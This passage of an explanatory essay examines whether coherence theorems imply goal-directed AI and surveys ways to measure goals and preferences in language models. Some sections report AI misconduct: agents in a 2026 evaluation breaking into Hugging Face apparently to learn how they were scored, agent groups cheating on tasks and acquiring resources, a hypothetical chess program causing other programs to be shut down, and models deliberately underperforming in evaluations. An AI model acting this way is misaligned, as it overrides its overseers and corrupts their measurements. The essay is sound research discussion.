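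The construction also narrows the common warning that a powerful system with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe. Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and it mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which somebody stubs a toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the worst result of the mistake is a stubbed toe. The warning makes sense when the mistake concerns something much broader, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. Utility functions that can be wrong in this way already describe goals.

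### Whole histories or states of the world

The construction works because U can depend on the whole history and on the action itself, so returning to an earlier state is never inconsistent in itself. The fruit trader who pays three cents to get back the same cherry is consistent if it wants to hold a cherry, then a banana, then an apple, then a cherry again. In Grace's everyday example, someone who pays to fly to Paris and back ends up where they started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted to spend time in Paris.

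The result changes if utilities are assigned only to states of the world at a single moment, and those states contain no record of what the system did. Such a utility function assigns no value to an action apart from its effect on the world, so twitching left and twitching right are worth the same if they leave the world in the same state.

Some readers thought Yudkowsky had obviously meant utilities over states, since the examples in the essay are about things like fruit and lives saved. Shah accepted this, but replied that the restriction to states comes from intuition and not from the mathematics. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to any set of outcomes, whether they are states at a single moment or entire histories. Choosing states is the stronger assumption.

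Shah also doubted that snapshots would be enough unless they were coarse and recorded only the features people care about. A complete physical snapshot would show the position of the robot's arm, so a utility function could still favour one twitch over another. Snapshots also leave out some things people value. For example, someone who wants to win a chess game without cheating cares how the final position came about.

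In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo (2019) examined the dispute and concluded that Shah was broadly correct, but that the issue was more complex than Shah had presented it as being. Ngo later lost confidence in the two definitions the post relied on, but stood by its main point.

### What the theorem does contribute

Shah later explained the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a way to compress a description of choices. With N possible outcomes, a full description of a system's choices has to give its choice from each of the N(N−1)/2 pairs. For 1,000 outcomes, that is 499,500 choices. If the choices are transitive, a ranked list of the 1,000 outcomes contains the same information.

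Lotteries make the problem harder because even two outcomes can be combined into infinitely many lotteries, too many to list. The theorem shows that if the choices satisfy the axioms, one utility for each of the N outcomes is still enough.

But those N numbers can be anything. Whether an AI system is dangerous depends mostly on which outcomes it ranks highest, and the theorem places no limits on that. Shah considers a universe without chance, in which an AI system can predict everything perfectly. Anyone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous should presumably think it would be dangerous there too. But the system would have no use for probabilities, so the theorem would establish little more than that its preferences are transitive, and it would be strange if that alone implied that AI systems will take over the world.

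Shah makes an exception for an agent that explicitly represents a utility function and maximizes its expectation. Shah expects such an agent to be goal-directed most of the time, because a utility function must be relatively simple for a system to represent it, and simple ones are particularly likely to produce goal-directed behaviour. Writing out the twitching robot's U in full, for example, takes a separate entry for every possible history, which is 7 entries for three steps but more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. A system that stores its utility function needs a much shorter one, such as the number of parcels delivered. The exception covers systems close to the 2019 definition of an optimizer, so evidence about a network's internal computation can support the conclusion that the network is goal-directed, which the coherence theorems cannot do.

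### Simplicity and prediction

The commenter who repaired Shah's construction thought that considering complexity could recover much of the original argument. An arbitrary policy over histories is a lookup table, and the table soon becomes larger than the universe. Any system people can build must therefore treat many histories as equivalent, which brings it closer to having preferences over states.

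Shah replied that people could build the twitching robot. Complexity rules out the vast majority of policies, but not every policy without a goal, since a very short program can twitch at random or always choose "A". Shah did agree with the broader point insofar as it is about economic efficiency. People want useful systems, and that may be a reason to build goal-directed ones.

Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, also accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound, but thinks it misses a connection. Every system can be modelled as an expected-utility maximizer, but for most systems this predicts their behavior poorly. Fernandez proposes that a system seems goal-directed to someone when modelling it as a maximizer is their best way of predicting it.

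This could be the best way because it saves effort. Asking which move would help a chess program win is a much quicker way to predict its next move than working through its code by hand. It could also be the best way because it gives a shorter description. A program that predicts the twitching robot could print "twitch" over and over. Another program could model the entire world, consider the consequences of each possible twitch, and select the one that best satisfies a utility function built to fit the robot. The second program is far longer and no more accurate, so by this test the robot isn't goal-directed. The choice of programming language changes the length of a program by at most an additive constant.

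Fernandez expects most systems that are best predicted as maximizers to seek computing power and try to survive, because an observer who imagined having the same utility function would usually see reasons to do both.

Shah replied that the definition is too broad. For many people without technical training, the best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, yet they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world. Fernandez answered that the definition is also meant to cover mice, and would fail if it implied that mice are dangerous. In Fernandez's view, a system becomes more dangerous as the optimizer that best models it becomes more powerful. A mouse's behaviour may be best explained by a goal, but the mouse has very little ability to achieve it.

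Another commenter liked the definition but doubted that it would help with a new AI design. To find out whether a system is best predicted as a maximizer, researchers would have to work out how it would behave and compare that with how various maximizers would behave. If they could do this, they could probably check directly whether the system would deceive people.

Shah regarded Fernandez's post as compatible with the original argument because it bases the case for AI risk on goal-directedness rather than on utility maximization alone. That case still requires showing that advanced systems will fit the definition. Fernandez thinks that most systems more intelligent than their observers will, but defers the argument for this.

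### Grace's argument for a push towards goals

Grace's first objection to Shah's argument is that it concerns what is logically possible, whereas people who worry about AI need to know what is probable. Even if coherence permits every kind of behaviour, it could make some kinds much more likely than others.

The second is that a system can look coherent when it isn't. Grace imagines a creature called Alex that twitches on the ground. Some utility function fits everything Alex does, so an observer could explain its behaviour as perfectly consistent. But Alex's actual preferences and beliefs may conflict with one another, and if Alex can notice and correct the conflict, its behaviour will change.

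In a more realistic case, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for a membership that excludes the morning classes and is more restricted than the original $5 one. If the assistant just likes agreeing to things, it has made no mistake. But if it wants the user to have both a good membership and money, and weighs these differently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change how it decides.

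Grace acknowledges that it isn't obvious what preferences are, if they are more than a pattern of behaviour. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. The first couple is enjoying the time together. In the second couple, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are stationary, but the second is more likely to drive off eventually because the couple in it has a reason to resolve their conflict.

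Grace then argues that correcting such conflicts usually makes a system more goal-directed. A system that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red ball will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is very unlikely to come to prefer one exact sequence of trades. Consistent systems also waste less effort. A company that cycles through three chief executives with different priorities will keep starting and abandoning projects, and will make less progress in any direction than under one of them.

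The coherence argument does not establish how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Grace notes that humans remain inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary by Grace, adds that a system will correct itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, faces a large enough chance of loss to make the problem a priority, sees the loss as a reason to become coherent, and can change its own preferences. Its makers might correct it instead. A commenter on Grace's essay suggested that a system might also find an easy way to avoid one particular money pump and leave its other preferences unchanged.

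Shah replied that Grace had misidentified the claim Shah was arguing against. Shah agreed that if a system is assumed to care about fairly simple things, coherence arguments have implications for how it will pursue them, but said they cannot show that a system must care about things just because it is highly intelligent. Shah questioned whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything, and could imagine a superintelligent expert system that did not.

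Grace suggested separating systems that weakly have goals from those that strongly have them. On this view, coherence might push a system from weakly to strongly having goals, but it would have no effect on a system without any. Shah agreed that this version of the argument makes sense, though neither claimed to know how strong the effect is. Their remaining disagreement was small, but the theorems still didn't support the step from intelligence to weakly having goals.

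### Does the concept apply to real systems?

Ngo thought that Grace had left a more basic problem unsolved. Shah had shown that every agent fits a purely behavioural definition of expected-utility maximization. Grace's alternative refers to preferences inside the system, but a footnote in the essay suggests identifying those preferences partly by whether they tend to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo argued that this is again a description of behaviour, so Shah's objection still applies.

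Ngo compared utility to health points in a video game, where characters die when their points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points within the game, and real people die if they suffer enough damage. It does not follow that a real person has a definite number of health points, or that anyone knows what that would mean.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, replied that a theorem showing that doctors should assign health points when deciding which patients to treat first would be a great advance, even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that health points could help with those decisions, but thought they would be a poor guide for designing an artificial liver, which requires understanding cells, tissues and metabolic pathways. Similarly, utilities can be useful in economics and still give little insight into how an AI system's goals arise from its concepts and drives.

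Grace's second objection faces a serious difficulty when applied to neural networks. The example of the parked cars is persuasive because one could ask each couple what they want. Someone would need an independent way to identify a network's preferences before they could say that those preferences conflict.

### When only the final state matters

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) assign value only to the state at a final time T, and obtain a constraint that does exclude some behaviour. In their setting, time runs in steps up to T, and the current state and the system's action completely determine the next state. If all the final states are equally valuable, every policy is optimal, so they treat that case as trivial.

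They prove that some policies are not optimal for any other assignment of values. For example, a robot in a building with a kitchen, a hall and a study can move to any room at each step, but its policy is always to stay where it is. If it is in the kitchen at the last step, it stays there, so the policy is optimal only if the kitchen is worth at least as much as the hall and at least as much as the study. The same reasoning applies to the other two rooms, so all three must be worth the same.

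The general proof works backwards from the end. Write V[S, t] for the best final value that the system can still reach from state S at time t. Then:

V[S, t] = the largest V[S′, t+1] among the states S′ that it can reach from S in one step

An optimal policy always moves to a state with the largest available V. Suppose that a policy moves to A from one state and to B from another, although A and B were available from both states. If the policy is optimal, A and B must have the same V at that time, so the final states that the policy reaches from A and from B must be equally valuable. A policy is not optimal for any non-trivial assignment of values exactly when inconsistencies like this link all the final states together.

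The constraint is real but can be loose. If the robot wanders at random until the last step and then always goes to the kitchen, its policy is optimal for any values that rank the kitchen highest, because it can reach the kitchen from anywhere in a single step.

The theorem also assumes that only the final state matters. The robot that stays where it is would be consistent if it valued not moving. Shah has accepted that calling a system a utility maximizer can be meaningful when we know how it would behave in circumstances that did not arise. He still maintains that coherence arguments do not imply danger without further assumptions about the world or about which utility functions are possible. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem shows that one such assumption can support a substantial conclusion, but it does not show that AI systems will satisfy that assumption.

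### Typical reward functions

The AI researcher Alex Turner examined what is optimal for most reward functions, rather than trying to prove that every maximizer seeks resources. Turner assumed that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, and that the agent cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. Under these assumptions, the optimal policy for most reward functions steers towards parts of the future from which the agent can reach more final states.

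Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The first leads to a single final state, and the second leads to a corridor from which the agent can reach any of nine others. Each of the ten final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the second door is the better choice for 90% of reward functions. If the state behind the first door is being switched off, the agent does better by avoiding it under most reward functions.

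The twitching robot doesn't contradict this result, because a reward function that makes twitching optimal is unusual. An earlier result by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares excludes the robot by assuming that extra resources would let the agent achieve strictly higher utility. Both conclusions depend on an assumption beyond utility maximization.

Turner acknowledged that people could object to the assumption about typical reward functions, since engineers do not choose rewards at random. Turner did not think this mattered much, because we can still learn a good deal about the underlying pressures from the result. The result is also about optimal policies, but a trained network's policy may be far from optimal.

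Shah and a critical reviewer of the original argument disagreed about whether the ability to plan is enough to make a system seek resources. Shah gave the example of Google Maps, which plans routes but does not try to acquire anything. The reviewer replied that Google Maps works only within a model its designers supplied. A generally intelligent system, the reviewer argued, would build its own model of the world, and any sufficiently sophisticated model would show that resources are useful.

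A similar exchange concerned chess programs, which became superhuman without trying to shut down other programs to free up computing power. One commenter described how a chess program could cause such shutdowns even if it had no representation of other programs. By searching many lines of play early in a game, it might fill the computer's memory, and the operating system might respond by shutting other programs down. The chess program would then have more memory and might win more often, so training could reinforce this search behavior. This hypothetical case shows that an objective defined entirely in terms of chess does not guarantee that a system will affect only the chess game.

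### Training as the missing premise

The dispute resumed in 2026 in the comments on Shah's original argument. One commenter argued that the objection about histories had never addressed the real claim. In the commenter's view, reinforcement learning usually grades later outcomes, so it penalizes strategies that keep returning to where they started. A system could in theory have an overwhelming preference for circular trades, but training would remove it. The commenter said this was why AI agents had succeeded in attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A collection of inconsistent local preferences, on this view, would have been too incoherent to succeed. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into the platform that July, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

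Another commenter replied that the argument has two parts. The first is that the system cares about outcomes, which needs its own justification. The second is that a highly competent system that cares about outcomes will seek resources and resist interference. The commenter took Shah to be saying only that the second part does not establish the first. The commenter thought training was a good reason to accept the first part, especially now that developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the system got the right result. The commenter strongly expected future powerful systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but thought that the lack of a proof left an important opening for alignment research.

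The second commenter is right about the logic. An appeal to training is an appeal to how people make AI systems, and Shah had said from the beginning that arguments of this kind could succeed. The training argument is also better than coherence alone, because it explains why a system would care about outcomes. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, lists it alongside an "external competition argument" and an "internal competition argument" as reasons to expect AI that ruthlessly pursues consequences, and considers all three directionally valid.

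But training removes an odd preference only if acting on it reduces reward in the situations that training covers. The mouse that learned to go to the upper right corner lost no reward by ignoring the cheese until the researchers moved the cheese. Grading a system on outcomes also doesn't determine whether it plans towards them or relies on learned heuristics.

The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that trained agents can work towards an outcome over many steps, in ways their developers did not intend. It is weaker evidence that their preferences are coherent, since an agent could break into a company's systems and still have gaps or cycles elsewhere in its preferences.

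People also disagree about whether older theories of AI risk explain the events of that summer. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe groups of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. Many writers had expected similar behavior because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that systems with very different goals will seek many of the same means. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) criticizes using this thesis to explain the attack, and argues that writers have defined it so vaguely that it may not have yielded any meaningful predictions.

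## Measuring goals and consistent preferences from behaviour

Every policy fits some utility function, as Shah's construction shows, so we learn nothing about a network just by finding one that fits its behaviour. A useful test has to show that attributing a goal to the network predicts its behaviour better than a list of what it does in each situation, or equally well with a shorter description.

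Most tests of this kind rest on an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We can predict a system from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, or we can take what Dennett calls the intentional stance. This means treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do whatever serves those desires if the beliefs are true. On Dennett's view, attributing goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system does, even if nothing inside the system corresponds to a desire.

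Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. Newtonian physics directly predicts that a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves its path unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. For the third example, a game-playing computer, they use the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. This network can play at a high level without tree search. A mechanical description would be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, but "it wants to win at Go" takes six words. The intentional stance can therefore be very useful for a system that does not search.

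### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. An observer watches a system's inputs and outputs and considers two hypotheses. One is that the system is a device, meaning that some rule maps its recent inputs and outputs to its next action. The other is that it is an agent, meaning that it has a goal and takes an action that best serves that goal, except on the fraction of steps where it errs.

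Each hypothesis covers many possibilities, since there are many rules, goals and error rates. The observer works out how probable each possibility makes the observed actions, and averages the results within each hypothesis. If the observer starts out thinking that agents and devices are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | actions) = P(actions | agent) / [P(actions | agent) + P(actions | device)]

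The averaging keeps the test from being trivial. A hypothesis that could fit almost any behaviour spreads its probability over many possible behaviours, so the observed behaviour provides little evidence for it.

In a small example, a mouse faces a junction ten times, with cheese on the left in five trials and on the right in the other five. The device hypothesis has two unknowns, the probability that the mouse turns left when the cheese is on the left and the probability that it turns left when the cheese is on the right. The agent hypothesis has only one, the probability that a mouse seeking the cheese turns the wrong way. For each unknown, we assume that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

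Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese all ten times. Averaged over error rates, the probability of this under the agent hypothesis is 1/11. Under the device hypothesis, it is 1/6 for the five left-hand trials and 1/6 for the five right-hand ones, or 1/36 overall. The probability that the mouse is an agent is therefore (1/11) / (1/11 + 1/36), or 77%. If the mouse turns left every time instead, the probability under the device hypothesis is still 1/36. Under the agent hypothesis, this behaviour counts as five successes and five failures in a particular order, which has a probability of only 1/2,772. The probability that the mouse is an agent falls to about 1%.

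The agent hypothesis gains a larger advantage as the situations become more varied. If the mouse finds the cheese at ten different junctions, once each, a device that needs a separate number for every junction gives this result a probability of 1/1,024. The agent hypothesis still gives it 1/11, so the probability that the mouse is an agent rises to 99%. However, this depends on which devices the observer considers. A device that turns towards the stronger smell would cover all ten junctions with a single rule, and the mouse would then be a borderline case, like the thermostat.

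Orseau and colleagues ran the test on a triangle that moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. A device could respond only to the square in front of it and its last move. In the table, a lower number means that the hypothesis explained the moves better.

| What the triangle did | Device (−ln probability) | Agent (−ln probability) |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
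| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have been enough | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The difference of 6.85 for the magenta balloon means odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The slow trip to the blue balloon also counts as agent-like, because a triangle that wasn't heading there would have been unlikely to arrive. The test only compares the explanations the observer has supplied, so it gives a 92% probability of a device for the random moves even though neither hypothesis explains them well.

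In another trial, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon but turned back before reaching it and went to the green one. When the observer assumed that an agent keeps a single goal, the device explanation scored 64.5 and the agent explanation 92.1, where lower is better. The agent explanation's score dropped to 30.3 when the observer allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, which made it the better explanation.

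Instead of choosing a short list of devices, an observer could include every program and give shorter programs more weight. But some of those programs compute which actions a goal requires and then take them, so any agent can also be described as a device whose program is longer by a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing programs for computing time as well, which weakens this equivalence. They call their definition of agency relative and accept that the answer depends on the observer's background knowledge. Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Dependence on the observer does less harm when researchers state which alternatives they compared, since anyone can then add another and repeat the calculation.

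### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they compare the goal-based explanation with random guessing rather than with a set of rules. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, is the one behind the mouse-and-cheese definition that Rajcic and Søgaard criticize. It has four steps:

1. Choose the decisions to explain and a utility function over their outcomes.
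2. For each level of expected utility that the system could attain, find the policy that attains it and is otherwise as random as possible. (Entropy is a measure of this randomness.)
3. From these policies, pick the one that best predicts what the system did.
4. Subtract the score that random guessing would have achieved.

The second step produces a predicted policy for every level of skill, so a clumsy system can still count as pursuing a goal. For a single decision, each policy chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility of the action). At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the policy gets closer to always choosing the action with the highest expected utility.

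Suppose the mouse gets a utility of +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese, and goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting policy has β = ln 2 and also goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The log probability it gives to the mouse's choices averages 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing would score ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two actions.

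Here are the two measures side by side. The middle mouse makes one mistake on each side in its ten trials.

| Mouse | Trials with cheese, out of ten | Probability of an agent | Maximum-entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 10 | 77% | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 8 | 65% | 0.19 |
| Always turns left | 5 | 1% | 0 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how well the utility function predicts the mouse's choices, whether the mouse maximizes or minimizes it. A working thermostat would score highly too. Its rule predicts its behaviour just as well as its goal does, but the measure doesn't compare the two.

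If researchers don't know a system's utility function, they can score the system against a class of functions and take the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if the class is broad enough and includes functions of the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because every policy maximizes some function. They therefore consider only utility functions over other variables, such as states of the environment. For the same reason, they note, measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would not be very informative, so a researcher has to name some effect beyond the text.

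One test of the measure used a windy grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top. Scores fell as the policies became more random. They also fell as the goal grew from one square to four, even though every policy in that test was optimal. More policies do well when a goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the system was aiming at it. When the utility function was not specified, the score stayed high as the goal grew, because the optimal policies headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked as if they were aiming only at those.

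The measure requires researchers to run other policies in the same environment, which may take too much computation in large environments. It also covers only the situations sampled. The mouse network that learned to go to the upper right corner would have scored well for seeking cheese during training, when the cheese was always in that corner. Both measures therefore give evidence about steering only in the situations tested, and neither requires the system to represent an objective internally.

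### Fitting a utility function to a language model's answers

Most studies of language models' preferences have asked the models which outcomes they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". A model could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers generally asked each question ten times, presented each pair in both orders, and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

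They then gave every outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers, and fitted these numbers to the choices:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 0.5 at 0 and about 0.84 at 1. If the average utility of *x* is 1 higher than that of *y* and each utility has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick *x* about 84% of the time.

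The fitted utilities predicted further choices better in larger models. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the fruit trader's, whereas random choices would produce cycles in about a quarter of triples. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. This is good evidence that the answers were consistent, and it isn't trivial in the way Shah's construction is, because a single scale had to account for choices drawn from across the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes.

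The test is weaker on completeness, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by how decisively a model chose, because the prompt did not let a model decline to compare two outcomes. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It picked the money when they raised the sum to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They interpret "always pick A" as a way of expressing indifference, and treating these answers as a 50–50 split made the utilities fit better. But a preferential gap would produce the same pattern. An agent that was exactly indifferent at $3,000 would take the money at $3,001, while an agent with a preferential gap might still have no preference. The example can't distinguish the two because it jumps from $3,000 to $10,000.

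GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which their preferences had been reversed, although Mazeika and colleagues say this does not indicate that current models actively resist having their values changed.

### How stable the rankings are

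Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same when they translated the questions into other languages, altered the punctuation and phrasing, relabelled the options, or put unrelated software logs before the question. Later researchers tested changes that were more likely to affect the utilities.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task models were doing when they chose between outcomes. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared 50 outcomes either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason before answering, and each made 122,500 choices.

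The models ranked outcomes in broadly the same order across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical rankings. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the changes were concentrated in areas such as human life, animals and the model's own preservation. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. The rate at which models traded money for a human life varied by a factor of 1.89. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing the death of one person for six of the seven world regions where that person might live. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

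In a companion experiment on which countries models prefer, the researchers compared these shifts with ordinary noise. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, versus 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is.

Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the context changed a model's preferences or its guess about what the user wanted to read. Either way, the fitted numbers do not describe the model across all its uses. A single utility function could still fit if it depended on whether the model is writing for Reddit, but a function that can be adjusted to fit any change of context predicts little about how the model will behave in a new one.

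*Incoherent Values?* (2026) instead varies details within the statements to test whether preferences extend sensibly to new cases. Current models were less coherent on this test than the earlier work had suggested, and reasoning appeared to influence coherence more than model size did. Questionnaires about cultural values have a similar problem. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan (2025) tested whether a model's apparent alignment with a culture is stable, whether it carries over from one issue to others, and whether prompts can reliably change it. The paper found significant limitations in survey-based methods.

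*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found some evidence of consistency when models chose between investments by answering with a single token, the unit of text that a model outputs. A language model gives each possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. For a one-token answer, this procedure is mathematically identical to a standard economic model of choice, in which people are more likely to pick options with higher utility. The scores of any language model can therefore be read as utilities, so the informative test is whether they stay stable. The models tested were largely coherent about the economic content of the options, and some behaved like textbook rational agents, but features that should have been irrelevant still affected their choices.

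*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such results vary with the prompt, the subject, the model and its version. It recommends using them to diagnose a trained system rather than as evidence of a stable utility function, which seems right. These studies all test whether a model's answers are consistent, and the evidence indicates that the broad ranking is consistent but its details depend on the circumstances.

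### Ranking an outcome and acting to bring it about

A model can rank outcomes consistently without doing anything to bring them about. For example, choosing "You save a child from terminal illness" in a survey does not save a child. To pursue that outcome, a model would have to recognize that some available action leads to it, and choose the action for that reason. If a program stored a ranked list of 500 outcomes and used it only to answer questions, its answers would fit a utility function perfectly, but the program would have no tendency to pursue the top-ranked outcome.

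The fitted utilities may belong to a character the model is playing rather than to the model itself. Mazeika and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to the results. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. The method recovered a recognizable ranking for each character, but this doesn't show that Llama was working to bring about either Sanders's programme or Trump's.

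Mazeika and colleagues tried to go beyond forced choices by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. The researchers argue that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. The result shows that the rankings carry over to a less restricted format, but the models were still answering questions about their preferences.

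Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. They first repeated the survey, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices correctly. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a supposed competition, telling them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. That outcome came from either the top or bottom third of the model's own ranking. A panel of three language models compared the entries written for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes without knowing which was which.

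Entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The models produced no better work when they could save 1,000 human lives than when nothing was at stake.

The same judges could detect differences in effort. When the prompt stressed the importance of performing well, entries won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Entries written to fund something plainly harmful won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no stated outcome, so the models did respond to some extent to what the sponsor would fund.

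A model might have doubted that the sponsor existed, and so had less reason to work for what was promised. The results for harmful outcomes are evidence against this explanation, but they don't rule it out, because training to refuse harmful requests could lower the quality of the work whether or not the model believed the promise. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most capable models, because of the cost. Still, this is the most direct test of whether a survey ranking motivates a model's work, and the result was negative for every model they tried.

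The rankings seem to influence some kinds of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman describe an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Advice and refusals resemble survey answers because in each the model expresses a judgement about the outcome.

Researchers can also infer preferences from a model's decisions instead of asking about them directly. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), models chose between actions with uncertain results. Preferences inferred from those choices described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. This method comes closer to testing steering, but the inferred preferences concern trade-offs within one task and may not hold outside it.

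### Do models use their abilities to reach a goal?

A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't fully apply the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. Shah was one of the researchers. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

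goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. If choosing blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and its real towers average 17 cm, the model scores 2/3. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

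To estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities, the researchers tested each part of the task separately. In the tower task, the model can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement has a random error of about 10%. They first asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded the error. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always picked the two blocks with the highest estimated heights. Other tasks had models divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or build the towers despite random disruptions.

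The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, even in tasks with at most five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first stage of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead with a poor tower. GPT-4o built a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but not when it also had to work out which arrangement to build. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

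The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks. The order was also similar in a test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling, which suggests that the score reflects something more general than skill at one task.

This evidence concerns how models pursue a goal given in the prompt over a task with several steps. Everitt and colleagues note that it does not measure any goals a model acquired in training, and such goals could explain the low scores. For example, a model trained to keep its answers short might stop measuring early. The method also relies on models doing their best on the separate parts. Arghal and colleagues cite work on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations, and a model that did so on the separate parts would get an inflated score on the whole task. The study also left out reasoning models because they often invented the environment's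 responses instead of waiting for them, so the results may not hold for newer agents.

### Systematic and inconsistent errors

If a model reliably steers towards the wrong outcome, it should fail in much the same way each time. Hägele and colleagues used this idea in the Hot Mess study to divide errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

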